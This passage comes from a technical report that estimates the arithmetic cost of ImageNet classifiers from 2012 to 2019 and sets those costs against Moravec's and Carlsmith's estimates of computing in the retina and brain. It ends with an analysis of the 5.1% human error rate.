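| Convolution 4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 112 | 0.66 |
| Convolution 5 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 75 | 0.44 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 38 | 37.7 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 17 | 16.8 |
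| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Total | | 724 | 61 |

AlexNet uses about 0.7 billion multiply-adds on one image, or about 1.1 billion if the count ignores how the network was split between two graphics cards. It was too big for one card of the time, so its developers spread it over two, and in the second, fourth and fifth layers each filter takes input only from the half of the maps on its own card. He and Sun put a later network, GoogLeNet, at 50% more than AlexNet, which implies about a billion for AlexNet and is closer to the count that ignores the split. The split is one reason published counts for the same network disagree.

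The VGG networks came from Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) kept AlexNet's general plan but replaced its large filters with stacks of 3 × 3 filters. Three such layers in a row cover the same 7 × 7 patch of the image as a single layer of 7 × 7 filters. With C input maps and C output maps per layer, the three layers need 27C² weights instead of 49C², and they set negative values to zero three times instead of once. VGG-16 has 16 weight layers and 138 million parameters, and VGG-19 has 19 weight layers and 144 million parameters.

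*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) lists 1.96 × 10^10 operations for VGG-19. The layer formula gives the same number of multiply-adds, which is 39 billion FLOP when each multiply-add counts as two operations. Published counts for VGG-16 include 15.3 billion and 15.5 billion multiply-adds. The formula gives 15.35 billion for the convolutional layers and 0.12 billion for the fully connected layers, so the lower count probably leaves out the fully connected layers.

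GoogLeNet won the 2014 contest, ahead of VGG, with far less computing per pass. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, designed most of their models to stay within 1.5 billion multiply-adds so that they would be practical to use. GoogLeNet's building block, the Inception module, applies filters of three sizes side by side and stacks the resulting maps. Large filters would need many operations on a deep stack of maps, so the network first condenses the stack with 1 × 1 filters, which combine the maps one position at a time. In the first module, 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels would need 120 million multiply-adds on all 192 incoming maps. Condensing these to 16 maps first reduces the total to 12 million, including the condensing.

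GoogLeNet also avoids the huge fully connected layers. It averages each of its final maps to one number and needs only a million weights to turn those averages into scores. The paper's layer table adds up to about 7 million parameters and 1.50 billion operations. The table lists 34 million multiply-adds for the first layer, which looks too low, since 64 full 7 × 7 filters would need 118 million. Correcting this would raise the total only to about 1.6 billion.

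By then researchers knew that deeper networks tended to do better, but only up to a point. When He and Sun added four layers to a network with nine convolutional layers, top-5 error fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, but with eight extra layers it rose to 13.6%. The deeper networks also did worse on the photographs they had trained on, so the higher error wasn't simply due to memorising the training set. This is odd because a deeper network could match a shallower one if its extra layers passed their input along unchanged. Evidently that solution was hard to find through training.

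*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, which groups its layers into blocks of two or three. A shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so a block whose layers compute F(x) passes on F(x) + x. If a block isn't useful, training only has to push its weights towards zero for the input to pass through nearly unchanged. Without shortcuts, a 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error than an 18-layer one, 28.5% against 27.9%. With them, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's hardly changed. The shortcuts add no parameters and almost no computing, except at the few places where the number of feature maps changes.

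The table below gives the number of operations each network uses in one pass over a 224 × 224 image. The error rates are for single networks on the contest's 50,000 validation photographs. Each network averaged its scores over ten crops of a photograph, so these error rates required ten times as many operations per photograph as the table shows.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Multiply-adds per single pass (billions) | FLOP per single pass (billions) | Top-5 error with ten crops |
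|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 18.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 9.15% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 | 15.5 | 31 | 9.33% |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 144 | 19.6 | 39 | not reported |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 26 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 6.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 60 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 5.71% |

The ResNet-50 parameter count comes from *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021), and the ResNet-152 count is a new calculation from the layer sizes in the ResNet paper. Simonyan and Zisserman didn't report a ten-crop error for VGG-19, but in their tests at a single image size, its top-5 error was within 0.2 points of VGG-16's.

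### Why VGG costs more than a network eight times as deep

ResNet-152 has eight times as many layers as VGG-19 but uses only a little more than half as many operations on one image. Two design choices account for most of the difference.

VGG works on large maps for longer. Its filters stop at every pixel of the full 224 × 224 image, and its second layer applies 64 of them to 64 incoming maps:

- 224 × 224 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 ≈ 1.85 billion multiply-adds

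That one layer uses more operations than all of GoogLeNet. ResNet's first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, and a pooling step then shrinks the map again, so all later layers work on maps of 56 × 56 or smaller. VGG-16 does about 30% of its computing on maps of 112 × 112 or larger, compared with about 1% for ResNet-152.

ResNet also reduces computation with a "bottleneck" block, which condenses maps much as GoogLeNet does. At 56 × 56, a block receives 256 maps, reduces them to 64 with 1 × 1 filters, applies 3 × 3 filters to those 64, and expands the result back to 256. This takes 218 million multiply-adds. A VGG layer that applies 256 filters of 3 × 3 directly to 256 maps of the same size takes 1.85 billion, more than eight times as many. ResNet-152 has 50 bottleneck blocks, and nearly all of them take the same number of multiply-adds because the number of maps doubles each time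 their height and width halve. Together, the blocks take about 10.9 billion, almost the entire network's total. VGG-16 uses slightly more, 11.1 billion, in the six layers that require the most computation.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how many operations it uses. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million parameters, but ResNet-152 does nearly 16 times as many multiply-adds. GoogLeNet has about a ninth of AlexNet's parameters and does twice as many multiply-adds. This happens because convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position, while fully connected layers use each weight only once per image. In VGG-16, the fully connected layers hold 89% of the parameters but do less than 1% of the multiply-adds. The second layer, which is convolutional, has only 37,000 weights and does 1.85 billion multiply-adds.

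Operation counts don't exactly predict running time either. In the *Rectifiers* paper, He and colleagues moved three of VGG-19's layers from large maps to smaller ones and gave them more filters, which left the number of operations almost unchanged (1.90 × 10^10, against 1.96 × 10^10 for VGG-19). On the same four graphics cards, a batch of 128 training images took 2.6 seconds instead of 3.0. Operation counts are the right measure for the comparison with Moravec, which concerns the amount of arithmetic, but they would be a poor way to choose a network for a phone.

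### How many passes went into one answer

Every winner of the ImageNet challenge used more than one pass per photograph. Averaging the scores from several passes helps because a network's mistakes depend partly on accidents, such as where the object sits in the frame. AlexNet's developers took a crop from each corner of the photograph and one from the centre, added the mirror image of each, and averaged the ten sets of scores. They also averaged the scores of five AlexNets, which together had a top-5 error of 16.4%, compared with 18.2% for one. With ten crops each, the five networks needed 50 passes and about 36 billion multiply-adds per photograph.

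GoogLeNet's contest entry went much further. Szegedy and colleagues resized each photograph to four sizes, took three squares from each, cut six views from every square, and mirrored them all, which makes 4 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 144 crops. They ran seven networks on every crop. Their breakdown on the validation photographs has the error at each stage:

| Networks | Crops | Passes | Top-5 error | Multiply-adds (billions) |
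|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.07% | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.15% | 15 |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 7.89% | 216 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 8.09% | 10.5 |
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 7.62% | 105 |
| 7 | 144 | 1,008 | 6.67% | 1,512 |

The last column is the number of passes multiplied by 1.5 billion. It slightly understates the computing used by the ensembles, because one of the seven networks was wider than the others. A network designed to need little computing therefore used about 1.5 trillion multiply-adds per photograph in the contest. The thousandfold increase in computing removed about a third of the errors. Szegedy and colleagues thought that so many crops might be unnecessary in real applications.

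Seven networks combined, with one crop each, were more accurate than one network with ten crops, even though all seven had started from the same random weights. The developers attributed the shared starting weights mainly to an oversight.

Cropping repeats work because the network processes the overlapping parts of the crops each time. Simonyan and Zisserman mostly used dense testing instead. They ran the convolutional layers once over the whole resized photograph, then slid the fully connected layers across the resulting maps like filters. With three sizes and mirrored copies, VGG-19 had a top-5 error of 7.5%. Using 150 crops gave 7.4%, and combining the two methods gave 7.1%. For a square photograph, the dense method takes about 400 billion multiply-adds and the 150 crops take 2.9 trillion (both totals were calculated for this report). Simonyan and Zisserman doubted that the gain from cropping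 justified the extra time.

The VGG results also show that a smaller ensemble can be more accurate than a larger one. The contest entry combined seven networks and had a test error of 7.3%. A post-contest ensemble of only the two best networks, using both dense testing and crops, had an error of 6.8%.

### The system that scored 4.94%

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the test photographs, the first published result below the reported human error rate. Their system averaged six networks, all or most of them similar in design to VGG-19. Most of the listed networks multiply negative numbers by a factor learned in training, instead of replacing them with zero as a standard network does. This adds almost no computation.

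The paper reports individual results for four of the six networks. Two of them share a 19-layer design, model A, which takes 1.90 × 10^10 multiply-adds per pass. Model B has three more layers and takes 2.32 × 10^10. Model C is as deep as B but has about 1.5 times as many filters in most layers, and takes 5.30 × 10^10. Widening adds so much computation because a layer's filters are also the input channels of the next layer, so using 1.5 times as many filters throughout means about 2.25 times as many multiply-adds. He and colleagues chose to widen the network because extra depth was helping little or even making networks worse. The same team solved that problem with ResNet ten months later.

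They tested densely, with mirrored copies and at several sizes. The paper doesn't give the sizes for the final system, but for model A it reports results with the shorter side of the photograph at 256, 384 and 480 pixels. The estimate below assumes that all six networks used these three sizes, that the photographs were square, and that the two unlisted networks took about 2 × 10^10 multiply-adds each. A convolutional layer's cost grows with the area of the image, so each size costs its area divided by 224 × 224:

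- six networks, one pass each at 224 × 224: 5.30 + 1.90 + 1.90 + 2.32 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 15.4, or 1.54 × 10^11 multiply-adds
- three sizes: (256² + 384² + 480²) ÷ 224² ≈ 8.84
- mirrored copies: × 2
- total: 1.54 × 10^11 × 8.84 × 2 ≈ 2.7 × 10^12 multiply-adds, or about 5 × 10^12 FLOP

Changing the assumptions moves the result as follows. All of these figures, like the estimate itself, are new calculations.

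| Assumption | Multiply-adds (trillions) | FLOP (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| The two unlisted networks cost almost nothing | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| The two unlisted networks are as large as model B | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Photographs are a third longer than they are high | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| Fully connected layers run on every window | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| Six image sizes instead of three | 5.2 | 10.4 |
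| The last three changes together | 9.7 | 19 |

The row about windows counts computation that scaling by area misses. He and colleagues applied the fully connected layers to every 14 × 14 window of the final maps. A 480 × 480 pixel photograph gives a 30 × 30 final map, which contains 17 × 17 = 289 such windows. The three sizes together give 419 windows, or 838 with mirroring, and each window takes 0.15 to 0.25 billion multiply-adds. The row about six sizes is based on the paper's remark that it combined sizes in the same way as *Spatial Pyramid Pooling*, which used six, from 224 to 560 pixels.

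The unlisted networks barely affect the total, and the other changes all raise it. Photographs usually aren't square, and the paper describes running the fully connected layers on every window, so 5 trillion FLOP is probably somewhat low. The true figure is unlikely to be above 20 trillion.

Estimates for other systems of the time are similar. *Batch Normalization* (2015) reports a test error of 4.82% for an ensemble of six networks, with cropping similar to GoogLeNet's. If the ensemble used 144 crops and each pass took as many operations as one of GoogLeNet's, the total would be 6 × 144 × 1.5 billion ≈ 1.3 trillion multiply-adds.

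ResNet's winning entry in the 2015 contest had a test error of 3.57%. It combined six networks of different depths, two of them ResNet-152s, and its best results came from processing each image at five sizes, from 224 to 640 pixels. Together, the five versions have 18 times the area of a 224 × 224 image. If the other four networks had between 34 and 101 layers, the entry used 0.7 to 1.0 trillion multiply-adds per image, or twice that with mirrored copies. It therefore used less computing than the 4.94% system and made fewer errors.

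The saving is easier to see in single networks. Model C had a validation error of 5.71% when tested densely at three sizes with mirrored copies, which took about 940 billion multiply-adds per photograph. ResNet-152 reached the same error with ten ordinary crops, which took 113 billion. When He and colleagues tested ResNet-152 at all five sizes, its error fell to 4.49%. This took about 200 billion multiply-adds, or 400 billion if they also used mirrored copies.

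## How do those counts compare with the retina and brain estimates?

At ten images per second, a single pass through AlexNet takes about 14 times Moravec's retina figure, ResNet-152 about 230 times and VGG-19 about 390 times. All three are under half a percent of his whole-brain figure. The complete system that reached a 4.94% error rate in February 2015 takes 54,000 times the retina figure, or about half the whole-brain figure. *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) described a network, EfficientNet-B2, that came within 0.1 percentage points of that error rate at 20 times the retina figure.

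For ResNet-152, the calculation runs as follows:

- one pass: 11.3 billion multiply-adds × 2 = 22.6 billion FLOP
- ten images per second: 226 billion FLOP/s
- against the retina figure: 226 billion ÷ 1 billion = 226
- against the V1 budget of 55 billion to 700 billion instructions per second: 0.3 to 4
- against the whole-brain figure: 226 billion ÷ 100 trillion = 0.23%

The figures in the table are all new calculations that apply the same steps to the other systems. Since the retina figure is a billion instructions per second, the second column also gives each system's speed in billions of FLOP/s.

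| System | Multiple of the retina figure | Multiple of the V1 budget | Share of the whole-brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, single pass | 14 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.01% |
| EfficientNet-B2, single pass | 20 | 0.03 to 0.4 | 0.02% |
| GoogLeNet, single pass | 30 | 0.04 to 0.5 | 0.03% |
| ResNet-50, single pass | 76 | 0.1 to 1.4 | 0.08% |
| ResNet-152, single pass | 230 | 0.3 to 4 | 0.23% |
| VGG-16, single pass | 310 | 0.4 to 6 | 0.31% |
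| VGG-19, single pass | 390 | 0.6 to 7 | 0.39% |
| Five AlexNets, ten crops each | 720 | 1 to 13 | 0.7% |
| ResNet contest entry, 2015 | 14,000 to 40,000 | 20 to 730 | 14% to 40% |
| GoogLeNet contest entry, 2014 | 30,000 | 43 to 550 | 30% |
| The 4.94% system | 54,000 | 77 to 980 | 54% |

The assumptions behind the operation count for the 4.94% system leave a range of 40% to 190% of the whole-brain figure.

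A whole network does far more than a retina, so multiples of 14 or 390 are no evidence that the retina figure is too low. The fairest comparison is with a network's first layer. In He and colleagues' 2015 networks, the filters of that layer were mostly detectors of edges and textures, which is close to what Moravec had in mind. ResNet's first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, each stopping at 112 × 112 positions:

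- numbers produced per image: 112 × 112 × 64 ≈ 800,000
- work for each: 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 multiply-adds, or 294 FLOP
- total at ten images per second: about 2.4 billion FLOP/s

Moravec assumed a million detections per image at 100 instructions each. ResNet's first layer makes nearly as many detections, with about three times as much computation for each, and the choice of units alone could account for a factor of three. The match is imperfect because the layer detects no motion, and filters of this kind resemble the neurons of V1 more than those of the retina. Still, the comparison provides a check on his figure of 100 instructions that doesn't rely on his programs.

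If the other 99% of ResNet-152's operations correspond to anything in the brain, they correspond to work in the visual cortex. Moravec's scaling puts the whole visual cortex at 750 to 10,000 times the retina figure, and a single pass of any network in the table falls below that range. AlexNet is close to the 10,000 MIPS he gives for finding objects in clutter, the last entry on his list of vision tasks.

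But a single pass through these early networks didn't match the reported human error rate of 5.1%. Tan and Le list ResNet-152 at 6.2% with one crop. The complete systems came closer to the human rate or beat it, but they exceeded the visual cortex budget, the 4.94% system by a factor of 5 to 70. Taken alone, this seems to count against Moravec's estimate. He assigned vision about a tenth of the brain's neurons, but that system would need half of his whole-brain figure just to label photographs.

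### How far the choices move the answer

A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, while the optic nerve has a million fibres. Giving a network a million pixels would multiply its operations by about 20. ResNet-152 would then take 4,500 times the retina figure and VGG-19 about 7,800 times, which puts both within the visual cortex estimate. The 4.94% system already used photographs of up to 480 × 480 pixels, so the same adjustment would multiply its operations by only about four.

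Twenty is probably too high. Ganglion cells of different types cover the same patch of the scene, so a million fibres carry information about fewer than a million separate points. Carlsmith divides the number of fibres by the 150,528 colour values in the photograph, gets about seven, and rounds up to ten. This task also probably doesn't need sharper pictures. When Tan and Le doubled the width and height of the images for their smallest network, its top-1 accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%, while the number of operations rose nearly fivefold.

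At ten images per second, Moravec's retina estimate works out to 100 million instructions per image, while ResNet-152 uses 22.6 billion FLOP per image. The ratio is 226 at any frame rate, provided that both work at the same one. It changes only if the person and the machine get different amounts of time, as they did on ImageNet.

People can take in a photograph very quickly. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe and colleagues showed people photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 milliseconds, and asked whether there was an animal in the picture. Reaction times include the time it takes to move a hand, so the researchers recorded electrical signals from the brain instead. About 150 milliseconds after a photograph appeared, the signals on trials without an animal began to differ from those on trials with one, so the visual processing must have been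 finished by then.

By Moravec's estimate, the visual cortex could execute between 110 billion and 1.5 trillion instructions in 150 milliseconds. A pass through ResNet-152 or VGG-19 takes far fewer operations than that. The system with the 4.94% error rate uses 5.4 trillion FLOP, which is 4 to 48 times more than the cortex could execute in that time. However, the "animal or no animal" task has only two possible answers, compared with 1,000 categories in the ImageNet challenge.

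The person behind the 5.1% human error rate had much longer, averaging about one minute per image, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. Some images took a moment, but identifying a breed of dog, bird or monkey could take several minutes of concentrated effort. The annotator used a web page that listed all 1,000 categories with 13 example photographs each, and could scroll through the list or search it. At the annotator's average pace, the system with the 4.94% error rate needs 5.4 trillion FLOP ÷ 60 seconds = 90 billion FLOP/s. That is 90 times the retina figure and less than a thousandth of the whole-brain figure.

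A minute is the right allowance for judging the published result, because the human error rate was achieved at that pace. But it is a poor measure of how much computing vision takes, since much of the minute probably went on reading category names and comparing examples, and Moravec's budget also covers the brain's other activities during that time. A glance is a better measure of vision, but then the human error rate should also come from a glance. Carlsmith cites one such experiment, by Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who showed people each object for 200 milliseconds. On unaltered images, the networks' accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the people's.

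The table shows how each choice changes the share of the whole-brain figure. The last row uses the lower figure of 7.5 million MIPS, which follows if the retina is as large as the geometry of the eye suggests.

| Choice | ResNet-152, single pass | The 4.94% system | EfficientNet-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten images per second, as above | 0.23% | 54% | 0.02% |
| A million points per image | 4.5% | 230% | at most 0.4% |
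| One image per second | 0.02% | 5.4% | 0.002% |
| One image per minute | 0.0004% | 0.09% | 0.00003% |
| Whole-brain figure of 7.5 million MIPS | 3% | 720% | 0.3% |

Depending on the row, the 4.94% system needs between a thousandth of the brain's estimated computing and seven times that estimate, so its position in the main table tells us little. The results for the single networks, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B2, are more reliable, since neither exceeds 5% of the brain estimate in any row. Combining the two least favourable choices would raise ResNet-152 to about 60% and EfficientNet-B2 to about 5%.

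### The same error rate for far fewer operations

A year after the 4.94% system, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reported a validation error of 4.9% for a single Inception-ResNet-v2 network using one crop. Tan and Le give a count of 13 billion multiply-adds for this network, about a two-hundredth of what the 4.94% system used. At ten images per second, that is 260 times the retina figure.

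EfficientNet-B2 needs 1.0 billion multiply-adds and had a test error of 5.02%, also with one crop. Tan and Le call these "FLOPs", but they list ResNet-152 at 11 billion, so they must be counting a multiply-add as one. The 4.94% system used about 2,700 times as many. The saving breaks down roughly like this (the breakdown is a new calculation):

- one network instead of six: a factor of 6
- one view of the photograph instead of three sizes with mirrored copies: a factor of 18
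- 1.0 billion multiply-adds per pass instead of an average of 26 billion: a factor of 26

Most of the saving therefore came from no longer repeating the work, and the rest came from a better network. The comparison with EfficientNet-B3 is less open to dispute, because its test error of 4.30% is clearly lower than the 2015 system's. It needs 1.8 billion multiply-adds, about 1,500 times fewer.

To achieve this, Tan and Le ran an automatic search over many small network designs, scoring each one by its accuracy multiplied by a penalty for the number of operations. Under this mild penalty, halving the operations raised the score about as much as a 5% relative gain in accuracy. They then enlarged the winning design, B0, by increasing its depth, its width and the size of its input images together. Increasing only one of the three works less well. At 1.8 billion multiply-adds, a version of B0 with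 extra depth alone reached 79.0% top-1 accuracy, while a version enlarged in all three ways reached 81.1%.

EfficientNet-B1 uses a sixteenth of ResNet-152's operations but ran only 5.7 times as fast on one core of an ordinary Intel processor. EfficientNet-B1 took 0.098 seconds per image, close to Moravec's rate of ten images per second.

### From classifiers back to the brain

Carlsmith also makes the comparison in the other direction, using his functional method to estimate the whole brain's computing from a classifier, EfficientNet-B2. He counts its billion operations per image without doubling them and assumes it runs ten times a second, which gives a starting point of 10^10 FLOP/s. He then multiplies this by an allowance for matching human reliability at classifying images, and divides by the share of the brain that does this kind of work.

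| Case | Share of the visual cortex's capacity | Share of the whole brain | Allowance for matching people | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The share is small because the visual cortex does much more than classify images. In mice, the activity of V1 also reflects how the animal is moving. Cadena and colleagues (2019) recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys, and the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In that half, the image explained about 28% on average, and a network trained to classify images could predict roughly half of that. Multiplying these gives ½ × 28% × ½ = 7%. By this loose measure, Carlsmith's middle value of 1% is cautious.

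The allowance is less well supported. A factor of ten covers the difference between the pixels and the nerve fibres. A factor of a hundred is roughly the extra computing used by a later network that copes better with unfamiliar photographs, and Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up the thousand. He also worries that the share may not mean anything, and borrows a comparison: "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" It isn't clear that this question has an answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth".

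Moravec's 10^14 is at the top of the low case. Reaching it from 10^10 FLOP/s requires the allowance divided by the share to equal 10,000. An allowance of 100 would be enough if classifying images took up 1% of the brain, but that is ten to a hundred times the share in Carlsmith's middle case. The method therefore tends to give a higher figure than Moravec's, though it depends on guesses for both the allowance and the share. It also depends on the choice of task. Starting from EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates several objects in a picture, would raise every estimate, because it uses about 300 times as many operations per image as EfficientNet-B2.

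*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a simpler version. Its author took a much larger classifier, CoAtNet-7, which needs 2.6 trillion FLOP per image, and matched it with V1 alone:

- neurons in the brain ÷ neurons in V1: 86 billion ÷ 280 million ≈ 307
- whole brain: 307 × 2.6 trillion × 10 images per second ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

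This is 80 times Moravec's figure. The author saw the problem with the premise only after collecting most of the numbers. The eye has 120 million rods, while the classifier's images have a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also assembles a scene from blurred fragments as the eyes jump, builds something like a three-dimensional model and follows motion. The author concluded that no algorithm yet covered what this region of the brain does, but posted the calculation anyway in case it interested somebody.

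All of these objections suggest that the brain needs more computing than the calculation estimates. Choosing a different classifier can lower the estimate by just as much. With EfficientNet-B2 in place of CoAtNet-7, the same method gives 307 × 2 billion × 10 ≈ 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a sixteenth of Moravec's figure. With the 4.94% system, it gives 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The brain is the same in all three calculations, so the wide spread reflects how efficient the engineers made their classifiers.

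### Training compared with running

Training ResNet-152 takes a billion times as much computation as classifying one image, while Moravec expected factory computers to be only 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own. These ratios are compatible because the first compares total amounts of computation and the second compares speeds.

The amount of work follows from the training schedule. He and colleagues trained their ResNets for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images:

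- images processed: 600,000 × 256 ≈ 154 million, or each training photograph about 120 times
- passes: about three per image, since working out how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass, so 460 million
- total for ResNet-152: 460 million × 22.6 billion ≈ 10^19 FLOP

This is about half a billion times the cost of one image, a little below the ratio Carlsmith reports.

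To compare speeds, we need to know how long training took. He and colleagues give this for model C, the widest network in the 4.94% system, which they trained on eight graphics cards for three to four weeks. At about 80 rounds through the training set, that works out as follows:

- total: 80 × 1.28 million × 3 × 106 billion ≈ 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP
- speed over three to four weeks: 14 trillion to 18 trillion FLOP/s
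- speed needed to run model C once per image, ten times a second: 1.06 trillion FLOP/s

The training machine was only 13 to 17 times as fast as a robot's computer would have to be, and the researchers made up the difference by letting the training run longer. The machine that trained model C was too slow to run the whole 4.94% system at ten images per second, which would take 54 trillion FLOP/s.

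Moravec's ratio would also have been enough to train much larger networks. According to the LessWrong post, training CoAtNet-7 took 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 77 billion times the computation needed to process one image. If a robot's computer could handle ten images per second, a factory computer 1,000 times as fast would finish the training in about three months.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the number of operations needed to train a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Over part of the same period, developers used far more compute on their biggest projects. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between those two systems, the second of which learned to play the board game Go. The ratio of training compute to running compute therefore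 depends on what developers choose to build and how long they are willing to wait for training to finish.

### What would count against the estimate

Moravec rated brains by the "smallest universal computer needed" to mimic their behaviour, so he meant both that 100 million MIPS is enough and that a much less powerful computer is not. Carlsmith estimates only how much is enough. In a summary of his report, he compares the problem to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an old one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

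If a classifier does a task within the budget, the budget is enough for that task, and no later result can change this. A classifier that goes over the budget proves much less, because somebody may find one that needs less computing. In 2015, the only program with a lower error rate than the human annotator needed half of Moravec's estimate for the brain to process ten images per second. EfficientNet-B2 later showed that the task did not require this much.

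Within four years, the number of operations needed to reach this error rate fell to 20 times the retina figure, below even the lower V1 estimate. Evidence against Moravec's estimate would have to come from failed attempts to reduce computing. If, after years of such attempts, the most efficient classifier at this error rate still needed well over 10,000 times the retina figure, the top of his range for the visual cortex, that would be decent evidence that his figure was too low. A mathematical proof of the minimum number of operations needed to recognise objects would settle the question, but nobody has one.

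The other part of the claim, that much less computing would not be enough, is harder to test with a classifier. EfficientNet-B2 uses between 3% and 36% of the computing estimated for V1, but it would contradict Moravec only if it did everything V1 does. The whole-brain figure is even harder to test because it has to cover everything a person can do. We can't tell from a classifier that uses 0.02% of it whether the other 99.98% is enough for the rest.

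Even the test of sufficiency depends on the classifier doing the task as well as a person. If matching people took 100 times as many operations as EfficientNet-B2, the total would be 2,000 times the retina figure, still within Moravec's range for the visual cortex. If it took 1,000 times as many, as in Carlsmith's high case, the total would be 20,000 times the retina figure, twice the top of that range.

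## Did a machine outperform people on ImageNet in 2015?

By the contest's scoring, ResNet clearly outperformed a person in December 2015. The famous result from that February was less conclusive. That system, which used about 5 trillion FLOP per photograph, had an error rate of 4.94%, slightly lower than the same person's rate on a sample of 1,500 photographs, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The contest's scoring was also an odd way to test people. When researchers later allowed one guess per photograph and accepted every correct label, trained people did better than the networks of 2015, and the best networks didn't overtake the best person until about 2022.

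### One person and 1,500 photographs

The 5.1% error rate belongs to Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in the Stanford lab that ran the contest. *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) recounts that he considered using Mechanical Turk workers and then paid undergraduates before holding a labelling party for his labmates, some of whom had worked on the contest for a while. They kept overlooking categories, and their error rates reached 13 to 15% even after he used GoogLeNet's guesses to cut the list from 1,000 categories to about 100. He concluded that the quickest way to get close to GoogLeNet's accuracy was to train himself.

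He practised on 500 photographs, so at least half of the categories were never the right answer during practice. He then labelled 1,500 test photographs, consulting 13 example pictures of each category, and got 76 wrong. GoogLeNet got 102 of the same photographs wrong, or 6.8%. Its error rate on the full test set was 6.7%, so the sample was about as hard as the rest.

Russakovsky and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.022 for Karpathy's lead over GoogLeNet. In their test, they treated the two scores as if they came from separate sets of photographs, but both came from the same set. A better test, calculated for this report, uses only the 118 photographs that one of them got right and the other got wrong. Karpathy was right on 72 of these and GoogLeNet on 46. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen about 2% of the time. So a trained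 person was probably better than the best machine at this task in 2014.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and then labelled 258, with an error rate of 12.0%. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs was 5.8%. About half of the annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the correct category was on the list. If the contest had used this annotator as its human baseline, machines would have passed it by 2014.

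Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's mistakes by cause. The last row below is the remainder after subtracting the causes they counted.

| Cause of the mistake | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Telling similar categories apart, such as breeds of dog | 28 | 7 |
| Not knowing that the category existed | 18 | none counted |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | none counted |
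| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |
| Very small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that distorts colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract depiction | 0 | 6 |
| Other | about 9 | about 25 |
| Total | 76 | 102 |

Fifty of Karpathy's 76 mistakes, about two-thirds, fall in the first three rows, where the main problem was his limited knowledge of the categories. A brown kelpie could fool him if all 13 example kelpies were black. Without those 50 mistakes, his error rate would have been 1.7%. GoogLeNet trained on nearly 1,300 photographs of each category, so it had far more chance to learn them. It typically made mistakes that people hardly ever make, such as missing the sunglasses on a person standing in plain view.

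For people, the contest was largely a test of memory for 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog. The machine's advantage was still real, because recognising a breed takes visual skill as well as memory, and a classifier that can do it has learned something about how dogs look. But most people who can't name a komondor can still see that it's a dog. Karpathy has since written that people jokingly call him the "reference human for ImageNet", a job that required "a lot of learning about dog breeds".

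### A margin of two photographs

Another 1,500 photographs would have given Karpathy a somewhat different score. The usual formula shows how different it might have been:

- error rate: 76 ÷ 1,500 = 5.07%
- standard error: √(0.0507 × 0.9493 ÷ 1,500) = 0.57 percentage points
- 95% interval: 5.07 ± 1.96 × 0.57, or about 4.0% to 6.2%

The system's 4.94% error rate is well inside this interval. On 1,500 photographs, that rate would mean 74 mistakes, two fewer than Karpathy made. To establish a difference that small, he would have had to label tens of thousands of photographs, which at a minute each would take at least 700 hours.

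The next table converts the main results of 2015 into mistakes per 1,500 photographs in the same way. The conversions are new here.

| Date | System | Top-5 test error | Mistakes per 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Karpathy | 5.1% | 76 |
| January 2015 | Baidu | 5.98% | 90 |
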